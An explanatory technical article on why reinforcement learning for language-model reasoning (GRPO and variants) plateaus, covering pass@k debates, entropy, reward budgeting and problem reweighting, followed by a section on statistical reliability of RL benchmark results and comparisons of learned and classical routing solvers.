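Yes, reinforcement learning usually raises a language model's accuracy quickly and then stops improving it, often at a lower accuracy than another training rule reaches from the same starting model. Much as in smaller problems, this happens because the model rarely samples the answers it most needs to learn from and soon settles into a few ways of writing. Researchers disagree about whether the training gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

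### Where the first correct answers come from

A written answer is an autoregressive joint action with one sub-action per token. On the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base writes about 3,250 tokens per answer. Even a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would allow about $10^{15{,}000}$ texts of that length. Yet Zhang, Lu and colleagues found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) that 10% of the model's attempts end in the right answer.

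Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, concentrates probability on texts that read like sensible mathematics. Many of those texts reach the same correct answer, so the model can find it by sampling. Human games gave AlphaStar a similar starting point. In both cases, reward can only strengthen successes that the model samples.

### Learning from groups of attempts

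Most of this training uses problems with a checkable result, such as a number or a program that must pass tests. A correct answer earns 1 and any other answer 0. The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, often eight, and the credit for attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

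where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group's mean serves as the baseline. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets a credit of +2.65 and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each of them gets +0.38 and the single wrong attempt gets −2.65.

Every token in an attempt shares that attempt's credit. The update uses the same clipping as PPO, and many versions add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

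When all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) drops such groups. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is $1-(1-p)^8-p^8$. That is 99% for $p = 0.5$, about 8% for $p = 0.01$ and 0.8% for $p = 0.001$. The model can therefore learn from a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts on only about one visit in 125.

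Problems also pull on the model with different strength. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, write the gradient of a problem's solve rate as

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\nabla_S - \nabla_F),$$

where $\nabla_S$ and $\nabla_F$ are the average directions that make the sampled correct and wrong answers more likely. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.0099 for one it solves once in a hundred tries, 25 times less. GRPO's division by $\sigma$ replaces the factor with its square root and reduces the ratio to about five. This is the plateau of the softmax policy again.

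### Does training widen what a model can solve?

The usual evidence in this dispute is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and researchers average this over a set of problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of two test problems 5% of the time before reinforcement learning. If training raises its success rate to 100% on one problem and lowers it to 0% on the other, pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

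In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given hundreds of attempts per problem. On two sets of mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the trained model solved a problem that the base model did not in only 0–1% of cases. Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied the same year with ProRL, a much longer training run, and reported that it solved problems their base model missed even with extensive sampling. Those gains came mostly on synthetic reasoning tasks unfamiliar to the base model.

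In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from models that already reasoned at length before answering. Their accuracy depends on the length limit, because an unfinished answer scores zero. Yang therefore splits each gain in pass@1 into *finishing* (more answers end within the limit), *reliability* (finished answers are right more often) and *reach*. Reach is the trained model's score on problems where its base model finished eight answers and got them all wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model finished eight answers and got them all wrong.

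For four of the 20 trained models, the base model often hit the length limit used in that training run. On physics problems, these four gained an average of 7.8 percentage points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability, while the other 16 gained 0.2 from finishing and 3.2 from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also rechecked 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Given 56 more attempts, the base model solved 87 of them. Another 22 did not recur when the models answered again, nine differed only in the form of the answer, and three held up.

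ProRL v2, a later model from the ProRL project, gained on physics entirely by finishing more of its answers. The result depends a good deal on how unfinished answers are counted. If Yang had counted problems as unsolved when the base model never solved them but sometimes failed to finish, ProRL v2's reach would have been 6.7 points.

### A controlled case of new solutions

The best evidence for new abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), which uses an artificial language in which every step can be checked. Each of the language's 20 symbols can expand into one to three longer strings, and each string contracts back to its symbol. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe pretrained a transformer from scratch on chains of single expansions and contractions. The model then had to reduce a long string to one target symbol, writing out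 each step within 256 tokens. It earned a reward for a well-formed answer with the right final symbol, even if the steps in between were invalid.

At the first of five difficulty levels, a solution made of single contractions fits within the step limit. At the second level, such a solution is one step too long, at the third two steps, and so on. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of the 16 problems at the first level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the last two. After training with GRPO on only the first three levels, the model solved problems at all five within 16 attempts.

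During reinforcement learning, the model learned to combine contractions into shortcuts that did not appear in its pretraining data. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can go from "bae" to "a" in one written step. Early in training, its successful answers used single contractions, but by about iteration 12,500 valid shortcuts outnumbered them. The model found shortcuts on problems it sometimes solved, then used them on longer ones.

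Copying successes did not work as well. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model trains on its own correct answers and discards the rest. This improved faster at first and then levelled off, because the correct answers also contained invalid steps, which the model copied. GRPO compares successes with failures. For a group with $n$ correct attempts, its push on any feature of the answers is proportional to

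$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n},$$

where $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong attempts that contain the feature. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and an invalid step appears in one of those two and in five of the six failures. The difference is 0.5 − 0.83 = −0.33, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning makes it more likely.

Whether a model learned the shortcuts depended on its pretraining. Models that had seen contractions in long chains learned them, while a model that had seen about as many contractions, but fewer in a row, did not. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger. On four levels of circuits too long to solve step by step, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 within 16 attempts, while the model before reinforcement learning rarely solved any within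 1,024.

These results are compatible with Yang's. "Hard" in the artificial language means too long, so the pretrained model knew each individual step but didn't have room to write them all. Yang would not count this failure as missing knowledge. But the shortcuts were new steps, and in the circuit test they also worked on inputs the model had not seen. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a reliable new way of combining known steps is a new ability. Neither study found that training gave the model a method whose parts the base model lacked.

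Training can also change the model very little. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This mixture scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

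Training made the model more accurate but its answers less varied. Sixteen of its answers to a problem had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. This resembles the early commitment that Landajuela and colleagues found in networks that write formulas. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, but the mixture has to run both models at every token.

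### Which problems improve

Training on a mixture of problems mainly improves those that the model already solves fairly often. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted a set of competition problems by how often a 3-billion-parameter model solved them, then trained copies of the model on different parts of the set. Focusing on the hard problems barely raised the reward on them. It still affected coverage differently from training on the easy ones, as measured by pass@128 (in percent) on three tests.

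| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on all problems or only on easy ones narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Training only on hard problems roughly preserved that range. The model gained 1.1 points on one test and the equivalent of one problem in 500 on another, but lost ground on the third. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps, pass@128 fell overall but kept rising on problems the base model had never solved, because the model was forgetting easy problems while it learned new ones. This may explain why ProRL gained coverage on unfamiliar tasks, where a model has little to forget.

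They attribute the pattern to the primacy bias that Nikishin and colleagues described in simulated robots, with pretraining as the early experience. In four models trained with reinforcement learning, a linear approximation around the starting weights almost reproduced the final model, with a KL divergence between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained by imitation, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. A model that stays this close to its starting point keeps most of its original features, which may not suit the problems it could not solve.

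Decugis and colleagues measured the uneven progress on software-repair tasks. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by $\sigma$, and tracked each task's log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training raised the log-odds in general but also stretched the differences between tasks by a factor of 1.23, so the easier tasks pulled ahead. They summarise the effect on repeated attempts with

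$$1-\text{pass@}k \propto k^{-b}.$$

Training lowered $b$ from 0.39 to 0.34, so halving the share of unsolved tasks takes about 7.7 times as many attempts with the trained model, compared with about 5.9 times as many with the base model. However, the trained model has a much higher pass@1.

But a low solve rate only weakly predicts which problems will resist training. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, evaluated 18 training runs from two base models on problems that the base model solved in at most 25 of 256 attempts. Runs by different groups improved on largely the same problems. The base model's solve rate had a correlation of only 0.19 with the runs' average gains for one base model and 0.29 for the other, while a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.9. The gains of a single earlier run from the same base model predicted a new run's gains better than any property Duan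 could measure beforehand. Gains correlated at only 0.25 across the two base models, so training may improve one model on a problem but not another.

### Problems that correct answers do not teach

Sampling a correct answer does not guarantee that the model learns from it. Chen and colleagues trained three models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and followed the problems that each model at first solved less than 10% of the time. For 24% to 47% of these problems, the model never produced a correct answer during training. For another 17% to 30%, which they call *unlearnable*, the model did produce correct answers, but its success rate was still below 10% at the end.

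They tried to remove the obvious causes. In one test, they stored and replayed correct answers so that every group had exactly one correct answer and seven wrong ones. This slowed learning on the other hard problems and did not help with the unlearnable ones. Groups of 64 attempts, direct imitation of correct solutions, looser clipping and removing the KL penalty did not close the gap either. So learning requires a group with both correct and wrong answers, but that may not be enough.

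Two measurements suggest why. The update from a correct answer to an unlearnable problem pointed in a different direction from the updates for other problems, so progress on those problems did not carry over to it. The correct answers to unlearnable problems were also often accidental. One problem asked for the volume of the region where $|x+y+z|+|x+y-z| \le 8$ and no coordinate is negative. The model treated the solid as a flat square with an area of 256, multiplied by an unjustified 1/8 and got 32, which is correct. Rewarding that answer reinforces a calculation that will fail on other problems.

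Training on related problems did not fix this. Chen and colleagues had a stronger model write five similar problems for each unlearnable one and break the original into simpler parts. The small model learned many of the parts but still made little progress on the original. Further pretraining on 20 billion tokens made the updates for hard problems more aligned with the rest, but the experiment did not test whether the hard problems then became learnable. Which problems count as "unlearnable" also depends on when training stops, because accuracy on some of them suddenly improved in longer runs. Accuracy on held-out problems fell in those runs, much like the forgetting that Nguyen and colleagues saw.

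### Slowing the fall of entropy

*Entropy collapse* commonly refers to a model's next-token probabilities becoming very concentrated as its accuracy levels off. In 2025, Ganqu Cui and colleagues documented this pattern and traced the fall in entropy to tokens that are already likely and receive high credit. Their two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict updates on those tokens.

The sum of the squared token probabilities, $\beta = \sum_a \pi(a)^2$, measures how concentrated a distribution is. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Entropy* that slightly raising a token's score makes the distribution more concentrated if the token's probability is above $\beta$, and less concentrated if it is below. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.46, so rewarding the first token makes the distribution more concentrated, and rewarding either of the others makes it less so.

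Feng and colleagues then train on only the 10% of tokens where the model's probabilities differ most from the average over the answer. Across seven tests and three model sizes, pass@4 was 4.58% higher on average than with GRPO and two related methods. Zhang and colleagues found that 4% of positions account for most of the gain, which also suggests that many tokens matter little.

In the runs that Decugis and colleagues compared, models with higher entropy gave less diverse answers. One cause is that penalizing failed attempts moves probability from the tokens the model wrote to others, including tokens it never samples. In any large action space, an entropy bonus can likewise raise entropy without adding useful variety.

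### Giving hard problems more weight

Other remedies change how much each problem counts. Decugis and colleagues multiply the credit in each group of attempts at a problem by $(1-\bar r)^{\alpha-1}$, where $\bar r$ is the share of correct attempts. The problem's influence on training is then proportional to $p(1-p)^\alpha$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it. This is largest at $p = 1/(1+\alpha)$, so training concentrates on problems the model solves half the time when $\alpha = 1$ and a quarter of the time when $\alpha = 3$.

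On software repair, $\alpha = 2$ kept $b$ at the base model's 0.39, so the hard tasks no longer fell behind. On programming contests, weights that peaked at solve rates between 0.25 and 0.4 gave the best pass@100. Weights that peaked at lower solve rates did worse because very hard problems give few successes and noisy updates.

Their method FADE adjusts the weight during training by setting

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p},$$

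where $\hat p$ is a running average of the solve rate. The peak therefore stays at the model's current average. FADE also increases the penalty on failures when entropy falls below a target. It gave higher pass@k than the best fixed weights for every $k$ on programming contests.

Reweighting cannot help with a problem that has no correct attempts, so other methods return to unsolved problems with extra information. Some provide hints or partial solutions during training. Yang found that two released models trained this way, QuestA and KnowRL, had a reach of at most 1.8 points. In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang also tested five ways of supplying the physical set-up of problems that the model almost never solved. On new problems, none showed a clear advantage over ordinary training. The model's solve rate on a problem rose only after it had sampled a success on that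 problem.

### A fixed budget of reward for each problem

If falling entropy caused the plateau, raising entropy should lift accuracy above it. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three GRPO runs of Qwen3-8B. For the first 500 steps, one run added an entropy bonus to the training objective, one added entropy to the reward, and one did neither. All three then trained for another 500 steps with plain GRPO. Both additions raised entropy while active, but afterwards entropy and accuracy drifted back to the plain run's course, and final accuracy was no higher. The test covers one model, one run per setting and a temporary change, so a longer or more selective bonus might still help.

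Jia and colleagues also question the charts behind the idea of entropy collapse. Averaged over 12 training runs with different methods, entropy falls as accuracy levels off, so the two look closely linked. Cui and colleagues' chart averaged 11 runs. But entropy changed quite differently from one method to another, which the average hides. If entropy fell sharply in half of the runs and stayed level in the other half, the average would still show a steady decline.

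Their explanation concerns how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer against a wrong one are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. For a reward difference of 1 and $\beta = 0.001$, the multiplier is $e^{1000}$. They trained Qwen3-8B with $\kappa$ at 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Accuracy leveled off sooner at larger values, but the smallest value slowed learning and ended with lower accuracy, so uniformly lowering $\kappa$ does not solve the problem.

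Reward budgeting makes the strength of the update depend on the problem. Each group of attempts gets a total reward of 1, which the correct attempts share equally. With $k$ correct attempts out of $G$, a correct attempt gets a credit of $1/k - 1/G$ and a wrong one gets $-1/G$. For graded rewards, the method first subtracts the lowest reward in the group from each reward, then shares the budget in proportion to the results. The table compares the credits for a group of eight.

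| Correct attempts | GRPO: correct / wrong | Reward budget: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.38 / −0.13 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.13 / −0.13 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.02 / −0.13 |

GRPO separates correct from wrong answers most strongly when the group is almost all wrong or almost all right. With the budget, the difference is $1/k$ and shrinks as the problem gets easier, so the model stops sharpening its answers to problems it has nearly mastered.

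For rewards of 0 and 1, Jia and colleagues work out what this rule maximizes on average, before clipping:

$$f(p) = \sum_{m=1}^{G-1}\frac{1-(1-p)^m}{m}.$$

Each term is pass@m divided by $m$, so the rule trains for success within one attempt, within two, and so on up to seven. The slope of $f$ is 7 when $p$ is near 0, about 2 at $p = 0.5$ and 1 when $p$ is near 1. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts up to seven times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one, while the ordinary objective counts both equally. Decugis and colleagues derive the same sum for an earlier method, MaxRL. Their software-repair runs support the idea on a different kind of task, since MaxRL kept $b$ at 0.37, close to the base model's 0.39.

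Jia and colleagues added the budget to GRPO and five of its variants, including Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, and trained each until accuracy stopped rising. The table shows average scores, in percent, over four mathematics tests and one physics test, and the change in percentage points from adding the budget. The Llama scores are pass@8.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Change | Llama3.2-3B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
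| GRPO | 59.9 | +6.7 | 19.8 | +4.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 60.1 | +3.2 | 24.7 | +5.8 |
| GSPO | 59.4 | +4.2 | 22.6 | +4.0 |
| DAPO | 61.9 | +4.7 | 24.0 | +2.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 58.0 | +4.4 | 23.3 | +4.8 |
| KL-Cov | 61.1 | +4.9 | 25.1 | +4.8 |

Of the 60 combinations of model, method and test, 57 improved, two stayed the same and one fell by 0.2 points. A different rule took the same models further, so the original runs had converged prematurely. The two entropy-based methods build on DAPO but did not consistently beat it.

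The gains are less precise than they look. Two of the five tests are AIME sets of 30 problems, so the largest gain on them, 10 points, equals three problems. These small sets count as much in the average as MATH-500, where Qwen3-8B's score changed by between −0.2 and +1.6 points. The paper describes the Qwen3-8B scores as mean accuracy over eight responses, but every score corresponds to a whole number of problems. Such averages would rarely do so, so the scoring may have been different.

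Accuracy rose with the budget even though entropy was mostly lower than without it, so the method does not work by keeping entropy high. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO raised the average by only 0.4 points, while adding the budget raised it by 6.7 points with the penalty and 5.4 without. The gain therefore comes from the budget, but these results do not prove that gentler sharpening causes it, because the budget also shifts training towards hard problems. The budget does not help with problems the model never solves, because a group without a correct attempt has no reward to share.

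## How are the benefits measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Most papers report either the average reward or the best solution found, and a method can beat another on one measure but not the other. The results are least reliable when some training runs get stuck and others do not, because a handful of runs may show only one outcome. Reported gains also tend to shrink or disappear when a method is compared with a strong program that does not learn.

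### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Average return | A mixture of very good and very bad runs |
| Best solution found | How many attempts it took |
| Share of runs that succeed | How close the failed runs came |
| Samples needed to reach a threshold | Runs that never reached it |
| Optimality gap | Problems the solver could not finish, if the average leaves them out |
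| Number of distinct good solutions | Whether the solutions differ in a way that matters |

Suppose that two methods each train five agents on a problem where the highest possible reward is 1.

| | Reward in each run | Average | Best | Runs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.78, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0 of 5 |
| Method B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.52, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2 of 5 |

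Method A is the better choice for someone who can train only one agent. Method B is better for someone who needs one excellent formula and can do five runs, since a method that succeeds in 40% of runs has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A best result is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because more runs can raise it but never lower it.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found a reversal of this kind in published results on Atari 100k, a benchmark where agents learn each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's evaluation used a maximum score, while DER's used the scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in CURL's way, it scored far above CURL.

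Picking the best of many candidates also favours lucky ones. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), researchers had a language model write and improve reinforcement-learning algorithms, and kept the highest-scoring program for each task. When they reran the winners on nine tasks, seven scored slightly lower.

Counting the samples needed to reach a threshold has a similar weakness. Suppose one method reaches the target after 2 million steps in 90% of its runs, and another after 1 million steps in 40%. Among successful runs, the second method looks twice as fast. But if every failed run has to be restarted, the first method needs about 2.2 million steps on average and the second 2.5 million.

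Researchers also define the optimality gap in different ways. For a route of length $c$ and a best known length $c^*$, papers on routing usually report $(c-c^*)/c^*$, while others divide by the larger of the two lengths. A route twice as long as the best known one has a gap of 100% by the first formula and 50% by the second. Agarwal and colleagues use the same term for the amount by which an agent falls short of a target score such as human performance.

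The number of distinct solutions depends on when two solutions count as the same. One round trip through five cities can be listed in ten ways, because the list can start at any of the five cities and go in either direction. A program that compares the lists could therefore count ten solutions when the agent has found one.

### When runs either succeed or get stuck

If half of the runs end at a reward of 0.5 and half at 1, the average is 0.75, which is not close to the result of any run. More runs only make this average more precise. With 100 runs, its standard error is about 0.025, so a paper could report 0.75 ± 0.025.

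Infrequent failures are easy to miss with only a few runs. If 15% of runs get stuck, the chance that none of five runs fails is $0.85^5 \approx 44\%$, compared with 4% for twenty runs.

Chance can also make two identical methods look different. Suppose every run of either method is equally likely to end with a score of 0.5 or 1. If researchers run each method five times, the average scores will differ by 0.2 or more in about a third of such comparisons.

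An average over a few runs can be far off, as it was for one of the programs from *RLDISCOVER*. On MountainCar, a hill-climbing task, each run either succeeded with a score of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. An early test of three runs included two failures and averaged −178.6. With ten runs, eight succeeded and the average was −144.9. At a failure rate of 20%, two or more of three runs would fail about one time in ten.

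In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had a language model design what an agent observes and what earns it reward. The paper's main results come from one random seed, but the researchers repeated the search with five. On the two easier tasks, every search produced an agent that succeeded at least 87% of the time. On the hardest, two searches reached 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

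*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) measured how common such patterns are by training PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated robot tasks. About two thirds of the resulting score distributions differed significantly from a bell curve. Some were lopsided and others had two peaks. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO's runs failed and scored near 0, but the range within one standard deviation of the average did not include those scores.

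For example, using rounded numbers, if 30% of runs score 0 and 70% score 800, the average is 560 and the standard deviation is 367. The reported range would be 193 to 927, which leaves out every failure and includes scores higher than any run achieved. Tanaka and Mahmood instead recommend the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores. If possible scores run from 0 to 1,000, the result here is 80%. Their measure would still miss a failure that affects fewer than 5% of runs, and five runs are too few to estimate a 5th percentile well.

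Results vary with the random seed, the choice of test maps and chance within each test episode. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates these three sources of noise. More training runs reduce the first, more maps the second and more test episodes the third. In that study, one common summary of whether agents had learned the task mostly reflected chance within the test episodes.

For bell-shaped results, a standard formula gives the number of runs needed. To detect a real gain $\delta$ 80% of the time, researchers need about

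$$n \approx 16\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$$

runs per method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs and a gain of 2 points takes 100. A single run can be enough for a quantity that varies little within the run, such as an average over many prompts, but not for a gain from training, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models.

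### Interquartile means, bootstrap intervals and profiles

Running everything 100 times is usually too expensive, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for statistics that work with fewer runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100k, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a smaller study might have reported. The usual summary was the median over games. To detect an improvement of 25% with it, they needed 25 runs per game, and for 10% they needed 100. They recommend three tools instead:

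- The *interquartile mean* pools the scores from all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 100, it is 3.5, while the ordinary mean is 15.1.
- A *stratified bootstrap interval* shows the uncertainty. A program draws a new set of runs from the recorded ones, separately for each game, so that it may pick one run twice and skip another. It recomputes the statistic, repeats this many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
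- A *performance profile* is a curve that gives, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceed it.

The bootstrap intervals were too narrow with only three runs per game but about right with ten. Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed published claims. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, they estimated only a 40–50% chance that the algorithm UCB-DrAC improved on another algorithm, PLR, although its developers had claimed that it did.

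Agarwal and colleagues designed these tools for sets of many tasks. On a single problem where some runs get stuck, the interquartile mean can leave out the runs that matter because it drops the lowest and highest quarters. If three of twenty runs end at 0.5 and seventeen at 1, it drops all three failures and equals 1. If only three of twenty runs find a rare solution, it drops all three successes. A bootstrap resamples only the observed runs, so five successes in five runs give an interval of zero width, even if failure is possible.

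A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each reward level, so it shows both successes and failures. If three of twenty runs fail with a reward of 0.5 and the rest reach 1, the curve falls from 100% to 85% at 0.5 and stays there until 1. A *Wilson interval* gives a range for the true success rate that allows for failures even when none have been observed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses one with 50 runs per method. When all 50 runs succeed, the interval is 92.9% to 100%. When five out of five succeed, it is 57% to 100%.

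Papers from 2026 differ in how many runs they use and how they summarize the results. *RL-IF* (2026) uses at least three runs and reports standard errors. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, and *XQCfD* (2026) both report the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals, using five and ten runs respectively. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the median and the middle half of 30 runs. If 15% of runs get stuck, a set of three runs will show no failures 61% of the time, and a set of 30 less than 1% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues described three to ten runs as the norm in 2021, so several of these papers use better statistics than older ones but no more runs.

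### Equal samples, equal time and equal tuning

A comparison is fair only if both methods have the same budget, and the result can depend on whether researchers measure that budget in samples or running time. Counting samples makes sense when they are hard to collect, as with a physical robot, but running time matters more when the simulator is fast. Suppose a new method succeeds in 60% of runs, and a simple one succeeds in 40% but takes half as long for the same number of samples. The new method wins when both get equal samples, but in equal time the simple method can run twice, and at least one of two independent runs succeeds 64% of the time.

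Hardware also affects running time. *Learning to Segment for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) reran one competing method on the study's own graphics processors because the method's published times came from faster ones. It also found that an earlier study had limited LKH-3, a leading classical routing program, to a single trial and had not given it the current solution, which made L2D, a learned method that uses LKH-3, look worse than it is.

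Comparisons often leave out training time. A solver that takes a week to train, as POMO did, and saves ten seconds per problem must solve about 60,000 problems before it saves time overall.

Tuning is harder to equalize. In Landajuela and colleagues' comparison of entropy bonuses, for example, the new bonus got more tuning than the standard one. Ideally, researchers tune on some problems and test on others, but *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that this has become less common on Atari. The paper's comparison of algorithms also gave very different overall results depending on which games it included.

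*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues, 2026) tuned the methods on half of the problems, tested them on the other half, and gave every method the same running time. Local search starts from a complete solution and improves it by small changes, such as moving one stop to a different place in a route. The agent chooses which type of change to try next. PPO and a version of DQN learned how to choose from scratch on each problem while solving it. The simpler learners included *ε-greedy*, which usually picks the type of change with the best average result so far and sometimes picks one at random. Other methods chose at random, followed a fixed rotation, or always took the type that had improved the solution fastest.

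Each method was run with ten random seeds on three kinds of problem. The time limit was 15 minutes for round trips and pickup-and-delivery routes, and 90 minutes for car sequencing, which means ordering cars on an assembly line so that no station is overloaded.

PPO was best only on car sequencing, and it took an hour to overtake random choice. On pickup and delivery, the rule that chose the fastest-improving type did best, with a gap of about 15%. PPO and ε-greedy were close behind. On round trips, ε-greedy did best, and it was the most reliable method overall.

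The deep-learning agents made fewer choices in the same time because each choice required running a neural network. Passing messages between their Python code and the solver, which ran in another language, added a delay that better engineering would reduce. Both deep agents were still improving on car sequencing when time ran out, so a longer limit might have changed the order. The researchers also left out the best type of change for each problem, to imitate a new problem where it is still unknown. The results therefore don't show how the methods would compare inside a state-of-the-art solver.

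### Learned solvers against classical ones

The largest differences between published and independent results come from changes in the test problems. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared learned solvers on the usual test, which places cities uniformly at random as in training, and on a new one. The new test has 228 round-trip problems with up to 100,000 cities, taken from public collections that include maps of real countries and circuit layouts. Each learned method had to use a single trained model for all 228.

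| Solver | Gap, 1,000 random cities | Gap, public collections | Solved, of 228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 (classical) | 0.00% | 0.03% | 228 |
| Random insertion (simple rule) | 13.1% | 14.1% | 228 |
| DRHG (learned) | 0.42% | 1.71% | 228 |
| ICAM (learned) | 1.65% | 13.5% | 197 |
| BQ (learned) | 2.29% | 14.0% | 164 |
| L2R (learned) | 4.49% | 8.06% | 228 |

ICAM, L2R and BQ build a route one city at a time, while DRHG starts from a complete route and repeatedly rebuilds parts of it. ICAM and L2R were trained with reinforcement learning, and BQ was trained to imitate solved examples. L2R was the weakest of the four learned solvers on random cities, but it beat ICAM and BQ on the public collections. Part of ICAM's drop may come from the test setup, since it got eight attempts per map in the usual test, on rotated or mirrored copies, and only one in the new test.

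BQ's average gap leaves out the 64 problems that it failed to solve, most of them among the largest. Without them, its average is slightly better than that of random insertion, which adds cities in random order wherever they lengthen the route least. If each unsolved problem counted as a gap of 100%, BQ's average would be about 38%.

On problems with fewer than 1,000 cities, DRHG took about 770 seconds on average to come within 0.10% of the best known route, while LKH-3 matched that route in 8 seconds. On problems with at least 10,000 cities, DRHG was faster, at about 3,000 seconds against 14,600, but its routes were 4.46% longer than the best known, compared with 0.08% for LKH-3. Changing one LKH-3 setting cut its time on these larger problems to 10,800 seconds and the excess length to 0.05%, so default settings can put a classical solver at a disadvantage.

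The choice of classical solver for comparison matters just as much. On six delivery problems with at least 10,000 customers, the learned solver SIL had a gap of 7.40%, compared with 7.86% for the classical solver HGS and 1.58% for another classical solver, AILS-II. Papers on learned solvers often compare against HGS but rarely include AILS-II, so a paper that used only HGS could report a win for SIL.

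In *FrontierCO*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across eight kinds of problem, including scheduling and choosing sites for warehouses. They gave 16 learning-based solvers and the best classical ones an hour per problem, and counted every failure as a gap of 100%. LEHD's developers had reported a gap of 0.72% on a standard test, but in *FrontierCO* its gap was 10% on the easier round-trip problems and 77% on the hard ones.

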